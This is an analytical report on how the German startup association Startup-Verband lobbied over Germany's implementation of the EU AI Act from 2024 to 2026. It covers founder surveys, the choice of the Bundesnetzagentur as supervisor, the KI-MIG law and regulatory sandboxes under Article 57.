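# The German Startup-Verband on implementing and simplifying the EU AI Act, 2024–2025

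## The association, the law and what startups said they feared

The Startup-Verband (Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V.) is the lobby association of German startups, founded in 2012 and based in Berlin. In 2024 and 2025 it tried to shape how Germany and the EU would implement the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (in German, the KI-Verordnung), is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its text was nearly final when the association sent its first paper on implementation to a ministry in March 2024. The open questions were which German authority would check AI systems, where companies could test them under supervision, how much paperwork the duties would bring and, later, whether some duties should start on time.

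### Who the Startup-Verband is

Most of the hard figures about the association come from its own declarations in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. Its July 2025 entry, the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V* (2025), lists 1,034 members as of 3 July 2024, made up of 1,015 companies and other organisations and 19 individuals. The association's own publications give a round figure of 1,200. In *Deutscher Startup Monitor 2025*, the association's researchers Hirschfeld, Gilde and Walk (2025) estimate that Germany has about 23,000 startups, so at most about one in twenty is a member. The true share is probably lower, because the association's network also includes investors and established companies.

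The association's money comes mainly from membership fees, followed by commercial activity. In 2024 it spent between 160,001 and 170,000 euros on lobbying, which took up the equivalent of 1.45 full-time posts. The entry lists 17 legislative projects, including the AI Act, digital visas, the notary's role in share transfers and maternity benefits for the self-employed. Having so many projects to cover may explain why the association's papers on the AI Act are short.

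Verena Pausder chairs the board, but in 2024 Nicole Büttner-Thiel, then deputy chair, spoke for the association on AI in parliament. She was also founder and chief executive of the AI company Merantix Momentum. By July 2025 the register no longer listed her as a board member.

Several other organisations take part in the same debates. Bitkom represents the German digital industry as a whole and runs its own startup programme. The KI Bundesverband represents AI companies. Allied for Startups, of which the Startup-Verband is a member, works at European level. Each publishes its own positions, and Bitkom also publishes its own surveys of startups.

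### What the Act requires, and from when

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as using AI to manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses. Among the systems it allows, the Act places the most duties on those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts or machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties,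 such as the duty to inform a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. The Act places few duties on the remaining systems.

A startup's obligations depend heavily on its risk class. A company whose software ranks job applicants must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one whose software drafts marketing copy may have to do little more than label its output. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, which sorted AI startups into the Act's risk classes, found that transparency duties were their most common regulatory burden because so many build on general-purpose models.

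The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks. Few German startups provide general-purpose models. *Startups und Generative KI 2024* (Hirschfeld, Gilde and colleagues, 2024) calls most companies in the field "implementers" because they build products around models already on the market. The duties on model providers affect these companies indirectly, through the information they receive and the terms on which they buy.

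Because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds companies directly. It sets the risk classes, duties and maximum fines, and the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Member states decide who supervises the rest. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines. Each must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop or test a system under an authority's guidance. The Commission told the Bundestag in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024) that states were broadly free to organise this supervision to suit their needs. States also had a few substantive rules to decide. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv pointed out to members of parliament that one was whether private companies may use biometrics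 to identify people remotely in public places. Germany needed an implementing law to settle these matters, and the association directed most of its effort at that law.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions were to apply in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. Most of the remaining provisions, including those on the high-risk uses in Annex III, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I were to apply from August 2027, a date also given in a timeline by Grass of the economics ministry. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of these dates, but startups still had to plan by the original ones when the association wrote its first papers.

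### What the association put on paper

The association's known statements on implementation are few:

- 25 March 2024: three pages to the economics ministry. That morning the ministry held a two-hour meeting with interested groups on implementing the Act, for which the KI Bundesverband (2024) also wrote a submission.
- 10 May 2024: a written statement to the Bundestag, ahead of a hearing of its committee on digital affairs.
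- 15 May 2024: Büttner-Thiel's appearance at the hearing, on the room that the Act leaves to national lawmakers.
- February 2025: a joint call with other European startup associations.
- 10 October 2025: the Startup-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), its comments to the digital ministry on the draft of the German implementing act.

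They reflect an aim that the association registered as a lobbyist on 7 June 2024. It wants Germany's implementation of the AI Act to be as lean as possible and harmonised across Europe, with a supervisory structure that is practical, open to innovation and able to apply and enforce the Act's requirements. The Lobbyregister's *Harmonisierte und praxisorientierte Umsetzung des EU AI Act auf nationaler Ebene etablieren* (2026) still had the same wording as the first version of that page (2024).

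The demands in this sentence are modest for a lobby group. They do not include repealing or postponing the Act or rewriting its risk classes, and the association accepts that the law will be enforced. "Lean" and "harmonised" are separate demands. Germany could apply the Act just as its neighbours do and still have slow procedures, or it could have a quick, friendly authority that interprets the law differently from the rest of Europe. Either would hurt a startup that sells in several countries from its first year.

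### The founder survey of early 2024

According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Büttner-Thiel told the committee that a current study by the association showed founders were especially worried about extra bureaucracy and harm to their ability to innovate. She did not name the study, but her description fits *Startups und Generative KI 2024*, in which these are the two effects that founders most expected from the Act.

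Hirschfeld and colleagues surveyed 306 German startups in January and February 2024. The association published the study with hubraum, Deutsche Telekom's startup incubator, as partner and sponsor, and Büttner-Thiel signed the foreword with two Telekom managers. The results on the AI Act centre on startups "with a generative-AI focus", meaning those that reported both that generative AI had a very large influence on their business model and that it was part of their product or service. These startups made up 19% of the sample, or about 58 companies.

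The survey put four common claims about the Act to the founders, two critical and two favourable.

| The AI Act ... | No generative-AI focus: fully agree | Generative-AI focus: fully agree | Generative-AI focus: agree or fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| inhibits innovation in Europe | 23% | 33% | 61% |
| is a competitive disadvantage | 19% | 29% | 54% |
| creates legal certainty | 6% | 8% | 49% |
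| builds trust in society | 4% | 7% | 48% |

The study's summary of key findings uses the middle column, which leaves out founders who simply "agree". In that column, a third see a clear brake on innovation, while only 7% stress the gain in trust. The last column includes the founders who simply "agree", and there nearly half of the group expect the Act to bring trust and legal certainty, and the critical claims lead by much less. The gap between "competitive disadvantage" and "legal certainty" shrinks to five points, or about three companies in a group of 58. Even in a perfectly random sample of that size, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The figures do show that many founders thought both that the Act would hurt them in some way and that it might do some good.

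In the focus group, 61% expected more bureaucratic work for their own company and 47% expected it to lose speed and capacity to innovate. These figures are the closest to what Büttner-Thiel told the committee, but they are forecasts, and the founders were poorly placed to make them. Only half of the focus group said they knew the contents of the Act well. The European Parliament had not yet voted on it. Bitkom's *Get Started Guide* (2024) dates the approval by the member states' representatives to 2 February, in the middle of the survey period, and Parliament's vote to 13 March. Germany had neither a supervisor for the Act nor a draft implementing law. In addition, 58% of the focus group were still doing research and development or testing a proof of concept, so most had no product on the market to which the Act's duties could apply.

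The answers are still useful. A founder who expects a heavy burden may drop a product or register the company elsewhere, even if the burden never comes, and a government that wants startups has reason to care about that. The survey is also decent evidence of the companies' priorities. When they named their biggest challenges, more than half chose each of the pace of technological competition and access to infrastructure and its cost. Uncertainty about regulation, chosen by a little under half, was a serious worry but not the main one. The survey does not show how much money or how many working days the burden would take, or which duty would cause it. It also provides no evidence about the people the Act protects, because they were not surveyed.

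The study's conclusions are more cautious than its headline figures. Hirschfeld and colleagues took the results to suggest that the design of supervision would now be decisive, and warned of the consequences if startups were fully subjected to the usual German administrative process. They asked for rules with little bureaucracy for most generative-AI companies, especially in their early phase. They still supported regulation, but wanted it to concentrate on competition problems and high-risk fields. The Act's risk classes already take a similar approach, which helps explain why the association contested the Act's implementation rather than its principle.

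### Later surveys and other kinds of evidence

The association's large annual survey, the Deutscher Startup Monitor, would have been a natural place to ask again once the first duties applied, but none of the 2025 edition's ten key findings concerns the AI Act. That edition drew 1,846 respondents, about six times as many as the generative-AI study. Hirschfeld and colleagues found that AI had become a core part of the product for 45.1% of them, so the number of companies with a stake in the Act had grown.

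Bitkom, separately from the Startup-Verband, surveyed startups about the Act in both 2024 and 2025. In Bitkom's *Kaum ein Startup kommt noch ohne Künstliche Intelligenz aus* (2024), a survey of 172 tech startups from February to April 2024, 25% expected the Act to restrict their own use or development of AI, and 33% saw a competitive disadvantage for their company. A year later, in Bitkom's *Startups setzen voll auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the shares among 152 startups were 45% and 43%. Bitkom states that neither survey is representative, but the 20-point rise in expected restrictions is unlikely to be due to chance if the two samples were even roughly similar. The rise came after the Act's bans had taken effect but before any high-risk duty applied, so it mostly reflected anticipation. The 2024 figures also suggest that wording matters. Far more founders in the Startup-Verband's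 focus group agreed that the Act inhibits innovation "in Europe" than told Bitkom that it would restrict their own startup, although part of that difference must come from the Startup-Verband's narrower group of companies.

In a December 2022 survey published by the KI Bundesverband, 50% of AI startups believed that the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. In the following year, the number of newly founded German startups with a link to AI rose from 204 to 341, according to the Startup-Verband's 2024 study. The generative-AI boom would have raised that figure under almost any law, and the figure doesn't measure how many companies left. Still, there was no general retreat from AI while the Act was pending.

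Better evidence would come from studying what companies do under the law. Folschweiller made a small start in a white paper from the Fraunhofer research organisation, based on workshops with seven founders from three teams between October and December 2025. The workshops covered how the founders were coping with the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products. Such a small group can show where a duty is hard to apply, but not how common the difficulty is. The appliedAI Institute for Europe instead classified companies from the outside, without asking for their opinions. The association can use its findings that the share of startups with high-risk systems was above what the Commission had assumed when it proposed the Act, and that the burden fell more heavily on certain industries and business functions. But the association would also have to explain why the expected costs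 of compliance had not, or not yet, affected how much money the startups raised.

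## One central supervisor: the case for the Bundesnetzagentur

When Germany had to decide who would check AI systems, it already had hundreds of market surveillance offices for goods such as toys, chemicals and electrical equipment. It gave the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. At the parliamentary hearing in May 2024, the Startup-Verband argued for a kind of supervision rather than a particular agency. In October 2025, it supported the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur.

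### What the association asked for in May 2024

Nicole Büttner-Thiel told the Bundestag committee that the association welcomed a comprehensive legal framework in principle. She compared startups to players on a field and said that a game needs referees. She wanted Germany to use few of the options that the Act leaves to member states, because much of the Act applied directly and differing national interpretations would hinder founders. Within Germany, she asked for clear responsibilities, a clear division of powers between the AI supervisor and other authorities, and enough competent staff.

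She argued against having several supervisors mainly because they could cause delays. If one authority checked data protection, another assessed risks and a third supervised the market, they might disagree, and the company would have to wait while they settled it. She also recalled Germany's approval scheme for digital health applications, where the responsible offices at first had too few staff and too little expertise to handle the submissions. A central AI supervisor could develop the same backlog, so centralisation alone would not have satisfied her.

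Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, a member of parliament for the liberal FDP, asked her to choose between the four agencies then under discussion: the Bundesnetzagentur, the cartel office, the federal office for information security and the federal data protection commissioner. She declined, saying that the members could judge the agencies' abilities better than she could and that the decision was political. When he added that the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states, were pressing for the job, she answered that supervision should be as central as possible.

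Her written statement to the committee probably left the choice open too. Funke-Kaiser had read it, since he asked her about a phrase in it, and he would have had little reason to ask for a preference if she had already stated one there. The association also named no agency in the aim it entered in the Lobbyregister that June.

The written statement also called for independent bodies to oversee the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence services, which the Act exempts. Büttner-Thiel suggested parliamentary control or a special supervisory authority, with allowance for the needs of security agencies.

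### The rival designs

Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI Bundesverband and head of the AI testing company CertifAI, recommended an existing federal authority, such as the Bundesnetzagentur. He pointed to data protection law, which the Länder enforce separately, and said founders had told him that their dealings with the authorities were much more intensive in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich or Baden-Württemberg. His evidence is second-hand and includes no figures, but two other witnesses, Büttner-Thiel and Patrick Glauner, also cited data protection as a failure to avoid.

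Kilian still wanted the federal financial supervisor, BaFin, to supervise AI in finance as an exception, because existing rules already required banks to validate and test the AI they used to model credit risk. A task force would keep the Länder and sector authorities' interpretations of the AI Act consistent. The Startup-Verband's 2025 position is close to this model.

Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, did not believe that one authority could supervise everything. He argued that AI is built into applications in fields such as farming and mechanical engineering, so those who check it must know the field, and each sector authority should acquire its own AI expertise. He thought the AI Act unnecessary, but like the startups, he wanted a quick decision on responsibilities and checklists that companies could rely on. His objection to a single supervisor is strongest for AI in physical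 products such as medical devices, because nobody can judge their software without knowing about the devices. It is weaker for recruitment software, which had no established product inspectorate.

David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, explained that the constitution allows the federation to create a central authority under its powers over economic law, or the Länder to supervise AI through their existing offices. In his view, Germany could not combine the two by having a federal AI centre work with sector authorities of the Länder, because that would be unlawful mixed administration. He favoured a federal authority, leaving the Länder tasks such as advising companies. However, he reported that his colleague Mario Martini preferred a treaty with the Länder, because a federal supervisor might otherwise check the AI that Länder authorities use.

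The data protection authorities had also put themselves forward, according to the committee's chair, Tabea Rößner. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv saw one argument for choosing them, which was that AI systems often process personal data, so these authorities would have to take part in many cases anyway. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, thought either they or the Bundesnetzagentur could do the job. The data protection authorities would need to learn product testing, and the Bundesnetzagentur would need staff who understood fundamental rights. For startups, choosing the Länder data protection authorities would have risked creating the differences that Kilian described. That objection does not apply to the federal commissioner, who was one of Funke-Kaiser's four candidates.

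Ehrig nevertheless considered the Bundesnetzagentur a logical choice, since it already coordinated other authorities under the EU's Digital Services Act. She was more concerned with complaints, and wanted one authority to remain the consumer's contact throughout the process. She also wanted an independent advisory board with the right to request information about particular systems. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for AI rules that protect fundamental rights, also asked for an effective complaints procedure and an advisory board. Both demands are compatible with the single contact point that startups wanted.

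### The association's answer to the ministry draft

The previous government's economics and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) produced the first draft of an implementing act, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. heise online's *AI Act* reports that the end of that coalition and the new elections then delayed the law. The new digital ministry (BMDS) circulated its own version, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), in September 2025, after Germany had missed the 2 August deadline for naming its authorities. The Weizenbaum-Institut, which studies the digital society, cited the missed deadline when it welcomed the draft.

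In its comments of 10 October 2025, the Startup-Verband said that choosing the Bundesnetzagentur was the right course for lean implementation. It approved of having supervision, advice and support in one place. It also accepted that specialist authorities in highly sensitive fields such as finance would keep their responsibilities, because a new structure could not quickly build the same expertise. But it wanted these authorities, like the Bundesnetzagentur, to help companies use AI lawfully as well as supervise them.

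The draft provided for a coordination and competence centre (KoKIVO) at the Bundesnetzagentur. The association's most specific request was that all market surveillance authorities meet there regularly, agree on common and binding interpretations of the Act, and publish them. Otherwise, it warned, companies might face contradictory requirements from a "mosaic" of supervisors.

In 2024 Büttner-Thiel had worried about two or three authorities having to reach agreement. The association now accepted that there would be several and asked for a procedure to make them agree, but it did not propose who should decide if they could not. It also did not mention the data protection authorities, although Büttner-Thiel had cited a conflict between data protection and AI supervision as one example. Hamburg, commenting on the same draft, insisted that the law involve the data protection authorities and respect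 the division of powers between the federation and the Länder.

### From cabinet bill to law

The cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, and the Bundestag published it as document 21/4594. The association's register entry of June 2026 lists no paper on this version. Other organisations addressed uniform supervision. KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) calls for binding guidelines for all supervisory authorities. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) adds that a product used throughout Germany needs one lead contact, whichever Land authority is formally responsible.

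The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments, wanted the federal government to do more of the work so that enforcement would be uniform and the Länder's costs would stay down. It objected to the principle of "one authority, one product", under which the office that checks a product also checks the AI inside it. According to Funke-Kaiser, the Länder had been eager to supervise AI two years earlier.

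The objection shows that the startups' demand for a single contact can conflict with uniform interpretation of the AI Act. If the medical device authority checks both the device and its AI, the manufacturer has one supervisor, but another sector's authority may read the same article differently. Having a federal AI authority check the AI in every product would make a uniform reading more likely but give the manufacturer two supervisors. The association is trying to get both advantages by requesting common interpretations.

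At the parliamentary hearing in March 2026, Kilian (2026) welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur because effective enforcement required equally intensive supervision everywhere. The legal scholar Botta (2026) pointed out that the agency supervised only what the law did not assign to another body. The power to authorise the bodies that carry out external conformity assessments was also spread over several authorities. DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of industry and commerce, found the supervisory structure partly opaque. *Position zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2026), by the digital economy association BVDW, called fragmentation the main risk to uniform application.

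Bundestag members responded in committee by adding a federal-Länder committee on AI and guidance meant to promote uniform application of the Act. The Bundestag voted on the law on 11 June 2026. It also passed a resolution welcoming the aim of a framework that favours innovation and limits bureaucracy. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), its executive Susanne Dehmel called the law good news for companies because it settled who was responsible for what.

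In July 2026 the Bundesrat let the law pass after an attempt to refer it to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The government published it in the federal law gazette on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Its main part, known as KI-MIG, came into force the next day, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

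### One answer or several?

Under the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority unless the act provides otherwise. The exceptions depend on the product, who uses the system and what they use it for.

| System and user | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Recruitment software in an ordinary private company | Bundesnetzagentur |
| The same software in a city administration | Authority chosen by the Land |
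| Credit scoring in a bank | BaFin |
| AI in a medical device | Authority already responsible for medical devices |
| AI that a media company uses for journalism or advertising | Authority chosen by the Land |
| High-risk AI in the federal police | Independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |

Under the AI Act, most startups that sell software to private companies outside finance and the media will deal with one German authority, which is largely what Büttner-Thiel requested.

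A startup with more varied customers can have several supervisors. Suppose it sells recruitment software to private employers and to cities in Bavaria and Saxony. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the private employers' use of the software, and an authority in each Land supervises the cities' use. All three may have to decide whether a function that merely schedules interviews makes the software high-risk. The company can send its question to the Bundesnetzagentur, the central contact point, but the agency can only forward it where the cities' use is concerned. The data protection authorities also keep their own powers. Market surveillance authorities must involve them where data protection is affected, but the company still has to deal with two bodies of law and two supervisors.

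According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the coordination centre gives other authorities expert support on request, coordinates their cooperation and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that cut across sectors. It also provides training, general information and recommendations for inspections. It cannot overrule BaFin or a Land authority. The association got the centre, but the act does not oblige the authorities to agree on binding interpretations or publish them, which the association had called indispensable.

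Roth-Isigkeit's argument may help explain the cautious wording, since a federal body that gave orders to Länder authorities would come close to the mixed administration he considered unlawful. It does not explain why the centre cannot bind BaFin, which is itself a federal authority. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on EU regulations, but a binding German interpretation would still have kept two German authorities from giving a company conflicting answers. Kilian's account of data protection suggests that this risk is real where authorities can decide independently, although the KI-MIG leaves the Länder a much smaller share of the work.

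The choice of supervisor can also affect whether a company must comply with an order while challenging it. The KI-MIG requires this for orders BaFin issues under the act, but contains no such general rule for orders from the Bundesnetzagentur.

The association's other requests on supervision were only partly met. The Bundesnetzagentur has the central role and BaFin still supervises the financial sector, as the association wanted. But the duty to promote innovation falls on the Bundesnetzagentur. Although other authorities may set up their own sandboxes, the act does not give BaFin or the product authorities the general supporting role the association wanted for them. Büttner-Thiel's wish for little national law was largely met. The KI-MIG mostly assigns responsibilities and sets procedures, with fines of up to 50,000 euros for certain breaches. It does not include the ban on remote biometric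 identification by private companies that vzbv had sought.

Consumer groups got a central complaints office at the Bundesnetzagentur. It forwards each complaint to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one that is, which falls short of Ehrig's wish for one contact throughout. The act does not set up an advisory board, but the coordination centre must regularly involve civil society, trade unions, business and researchers. The data protection authorities did not get the leading role. The act created the independent chamber for sensitive uses in policing, migration and justice, although Fetic had seen a case for the data protection authorities at least in the justice system. The chamber consists of the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, who may not take instructions from anyone. The Länder remain responsible for supervising AI used by their own bodies,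 including their police.

Centralising supervision in Germany could do little about the patchwork between member states, which Büttner-Thiel mentioned first. A startup that sells in five countries may still have to deal with five national supervisors. These supervisors coordinate through a European board, and the Commission's digital omnibus would give the EU AI Office a larger role.

The federal government must evaluate the German structure by the end of January 2028 and again by the end of July 2029. The second evaluation must consider how practical and innovation-friendly companies find the structure.

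## Regulatory sandboxes and advice for startups

The Bundesnetzagentur has to advise companies on the AI Act as well as supervise them. Under the ministry draft, it would answer general questions through an AI service desk and work with a few companies on difficult cases for several months in a regulatory sandbox. The Startup-Verband welcomed both. It also wanted the sandbox to offer binding conformity checks, which would have a much stronger legal effect than anything the AI Act provides for sandboxes.

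### How a sandbox works under Article 57

The word "sandbox" may suggest a place where companies can ignore the law for a while. Some German laws do contain experimentation clauses that suspend rules temporarily, but Article 57 of the AI Act works differently. As Patrick Glauner told the Bundestag committee in May 2024, its sandboxes do not lower the Act's requirements. A company goes through four steps:

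1. **Application.** The company applies to the authority that runs the sandbox, which should decide within three months. Startups and other small companies have priority and generally pay nothing.
2. **Plan.** The company and the authority agree on the project's goals, scope, duration, roles and safeguards.
3. **Supervised development and testing.** For a limited time before the product goes on the market, the company develops, trains and tests it while the authority explains what the law expects. The tests can take place under real conditions. If a serious risk appears that nobody can contain, the authority can stop them.
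4. **Exit report.** The authority describes the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also confirms in writing what the company completed successfully.

The company can use these documents in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities and the external bodies that assess some high-risk products must take them positively into account to speed up the procedure. But the exit report is not a certificate, and ZEVEDI, a Hessian research network on digitalisation, points out in its *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* that the report has nothing like the force of a court judgment.

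If a provider keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. This protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for them took part in the sandbox and gave guidance. The protection matters mostly in tests under real conditions, because the Act largely exempts development work before a product reaches the market. The provider is still liable for any damage its experiments cause to others.

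### What the association asked for

At the 2024 hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel described sandboxes as a possible fast lane for young companies. She did not want a startup's first five employees all to work on compliance. She said access had to be simple and proposed admitting a company as a whole, because startups often change their product and would otherwise need approval for each new use. This fits badly with Article 57, under which the sandbox plan concerns a particular system. An authority can hardly assess the risks of a use that the company has not thought of yet, although a plan could allow for changes.

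She also said that advisers should have targets and incentives that reward them for making innovation possible within the law. Other employees of the same authority should check conformity, since one person could hardly do both jobs. Companies had to be able to speak openly, which would be very difficult with someone who was only looking for mistakes. She said this worked very well in the UK but named no specific scheme and gave no results.

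Advisers have a reason to play down problems if their targets count the products that reach the market. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) proposed more neutral measures for the Bundesnetzagentur's advice, such as processing times, the number of users and the quality of the advice. She wanted a first review after 12 months.

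In October 2025 the Startup-Verband praised the planned service desk as a reliable contact for young companies without legal departments. It thought practical advice could also build trust among investors and customers, and it welcomed the priority for startups in both schemes. It added that binding conformity checks would make the sandbox especially valuable. It said the checks would make access easier for young companies and give them a direct reason to take part, since the results would count towards market readiness and legal certainty. The association did not say who would carry out the checks or whom they would bind.

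### What the Hesse pilot found

In May 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, Hesse's digital ministry and the federal data protection commissioner began a seven-month sandbox pilot. Two companies developing medical products took part for about five months. Each worked through an agreed plan and received an exit report with recommendations. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it could safely use under the law, so the pilot included no technical testing. The participants instead spent much of their time on how the AI Act overlaps with medical device and data protection law.

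According to ZEVEDI, companies mainly expect advice from a sandbox, often more than the authorities can give. Officials can explain what the law requires but cannot act as the company's lawyers. Confidentiality was a particular concern, which supports Büttner-Thiel's point about openness. The two companies also benefited from contact with experts in other authorities.

The recommendations on admission are less favourable to the average startup. ZEVEDI recommends that applicants bring a substantial legal uncertainty that other companies share and that an ordinary law firm could not easily resolve, so that the sandbox does not become a general advice centre. Their product should be mature enough to test but still open to changes. They should also provide competent staff with enough time for the project, which a very small company may struggle to do. The service desk is therefore likely to matter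 more than the sandbox to most of the association's members.

The pilot's main limitation is that it tried out the advice that Article 57 provides for, but not the supervised testing. It also involved only two companies from one industry, which is enough to reveal practical problems but not to show that a sandbox brings products to market sooner. ZEVEDI gives no figures for time or money saved. Hesse's digital ministry helped run the pilot and also funds ZEVEDI.

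### Could a conformity check be binding?

The association's request can mean two things. The first is that an external body carries out the conformity assessment the Act already requires, but alongside the sandbox. This could save time for medical device startups, which often need such a body's certificate. It would be compatible with the Act as long as the body stayed independent and did not advise the company it was assessing.

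The other possibility is that the authority itself examines the system and its finding binds later supervisors. That would go well beyond Article 57, under which an exit report receives only positive consideration. Kilian Groß of the European Commission told the Bundestag committee that national law may go further than the Act only where the Act expressly says so. Member states may add some rules on how people use AI, but not on placing AI products on the market. A German sandbox certificate that replaced the Act's conformity assessment would therefore probably break EU law.

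Such a certificate also could not bind supervisors in France or Poland, so it fits poorly with the association's wish for harmonised rules. Even the Bundesnetzagentur could hardly promise not to act against a product that later proved dangerous, because Article 57 preserves the authorities' power to intervene. The association sent its request to a German ministry, but only EU lawmakers could grant this version of it. Germany could more easily require an authority to give reasons when it departs from an exit report.

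The request also conflicts with Büttner-Thiel's wish to separate advice from checking. A company that knows its time in the sandbox will end with a binding verdict has a reason to hide weaknesses from its advisers. Two teams within the Bundesnetzagentur could solve part of this problem. One would help the company prepare, and the other would examine the finished system if the company asked for a check. So that the company could still speak openly to its advisers, the second team would have to work without their notes. It would then repeat some of their work, and the sandbox would save less time than intended.

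Separating sandbox supervision too much from later market surveillance also causes problems. Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, criticises a draft from North Rhine-Westphalia, which wants to be the first Land with its own AI Act sandbox, for separating the two. He fears that the draft will produce legal uncertainty rather than innovation. Büttner-Thiel's model reduces this risk because both teams would belong to one authority.

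### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a startup with eight employees develops software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for private employers. This is a high-risk use, but the Act lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself, without prior approval from an authority. The startup checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Robert Kilian told the committee that this assessment worried companies most, because they had no experience with it.

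A startup first has to get into the sandbox. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Policy Brief AI Regulatory Sandbox* recommends giving priority to systems that are highly novel, legally uncertain and useful to society. Under those criteria, a startup with an ordinary CV ranker would have a weak case, even with priority for startups. It would have a better chance if it brought a question that many companies share, such as how to show that rankings stay fair as the supplier keeps updating the underlying language model.

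If the Bundesnetzagentur admits the startup, the agency can comment on the risk analysis, the fairness tests and how recruiters can overrule a ranking. The startup can try the software with an employer without risking a fine under the AI Act, provided it follows the sandbox plan and the agency's guidance. Testing the software on old applications would be harder, because Article 59 allows companies to reuse personal data in a sandbox only under narrow conditions and for a substantial public interest. A commercial hiring tool probably doesn't qualify, so the startup would need another legal basis.

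The startup leaves the sandbox with an exit report that it can add to its documentation and show to customers. The startup still has to do its own conformity assessment. If a supervisor later finds a fault, the report counts in the startup's favour, but the supervisor can demand changes.

A binding check would remove most of that risk in Germany for the version the authority examined. This could greatly help a small company negotiating with a cautious employer. But it would not stop a rejected applicant from suing for discrimination, and a substantial change to the software would require a new assessment. The check would also add an official examination that the Act does not require. If large employers came to expect the certificate, startups outside the sandbox would be at a disadvantage. ZEVEDI already lists market distortion as an unsolved problem for sandboxes without binding checks.

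### Section 13, staffing and the start date

Section 13 of the German bill required the Bundesnetzagentur to set up at least one sandbox and to give small companies and startups priority. It also included universities and their spin-offs and involved the data protection authorities. The ministry draft had relied mainly on the AI Act for the legal effect of taking part in a sandbox, so it did not create the binding check that the association wanted.

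KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) welcomes the clause but criticises it for setting neither admission criteria nor a deadline for decisions. The bill did treat 30 days of silence from the authority as approval for tests of high-risk systems under real conditions. EU law fills part of the gap with its three-month limit and common rules that the Commission published in draft in December 2025, but it does not treat silence as admission to the sandbox.

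Fetic thought the clause was not ambitious enough. She wanted each sandbox to have enough money for real or simulated testing as well as legal guidance, and one lead authority to coordinate the others. The lack of testing in the Hesse pilot makes her concern about funding for testing plausible.

Staffing may limit the scheme more than the wording of the law. Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), the body that reviews the cost of federal bills, put the annual cost of the whole bill, not just the sandbox, at about 15.9 million euros for the federal administration and about 33.1 million for the Länder. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported that the government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, despite its new tasks under the AI Act and other laws, and that the gap between its staff and its calculated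 needs had become huge. The backlog that Büttner-Thiel feared in 2024 is therefore a realistic prospect, and binding checks would make it worse because they require a more thorough examination than advice does.

Some critics also worry that sandboxes weaken public control. In *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, Menhard (2026) argues that a separate German law on testing technology in public administration violates democratic principles, scientific standards and transparency. Her criticism does not apply directly to Article 57, which leaves the Act's requirements and the supervisors' powers in place. Transparency is still a concern, because the authority may publish an exit report only if the company agrees. Job applicants whose CVs a startup used in a trial might never learn what the authority found. ZEVEDI recommends publishing a short anonymised summary of every case.

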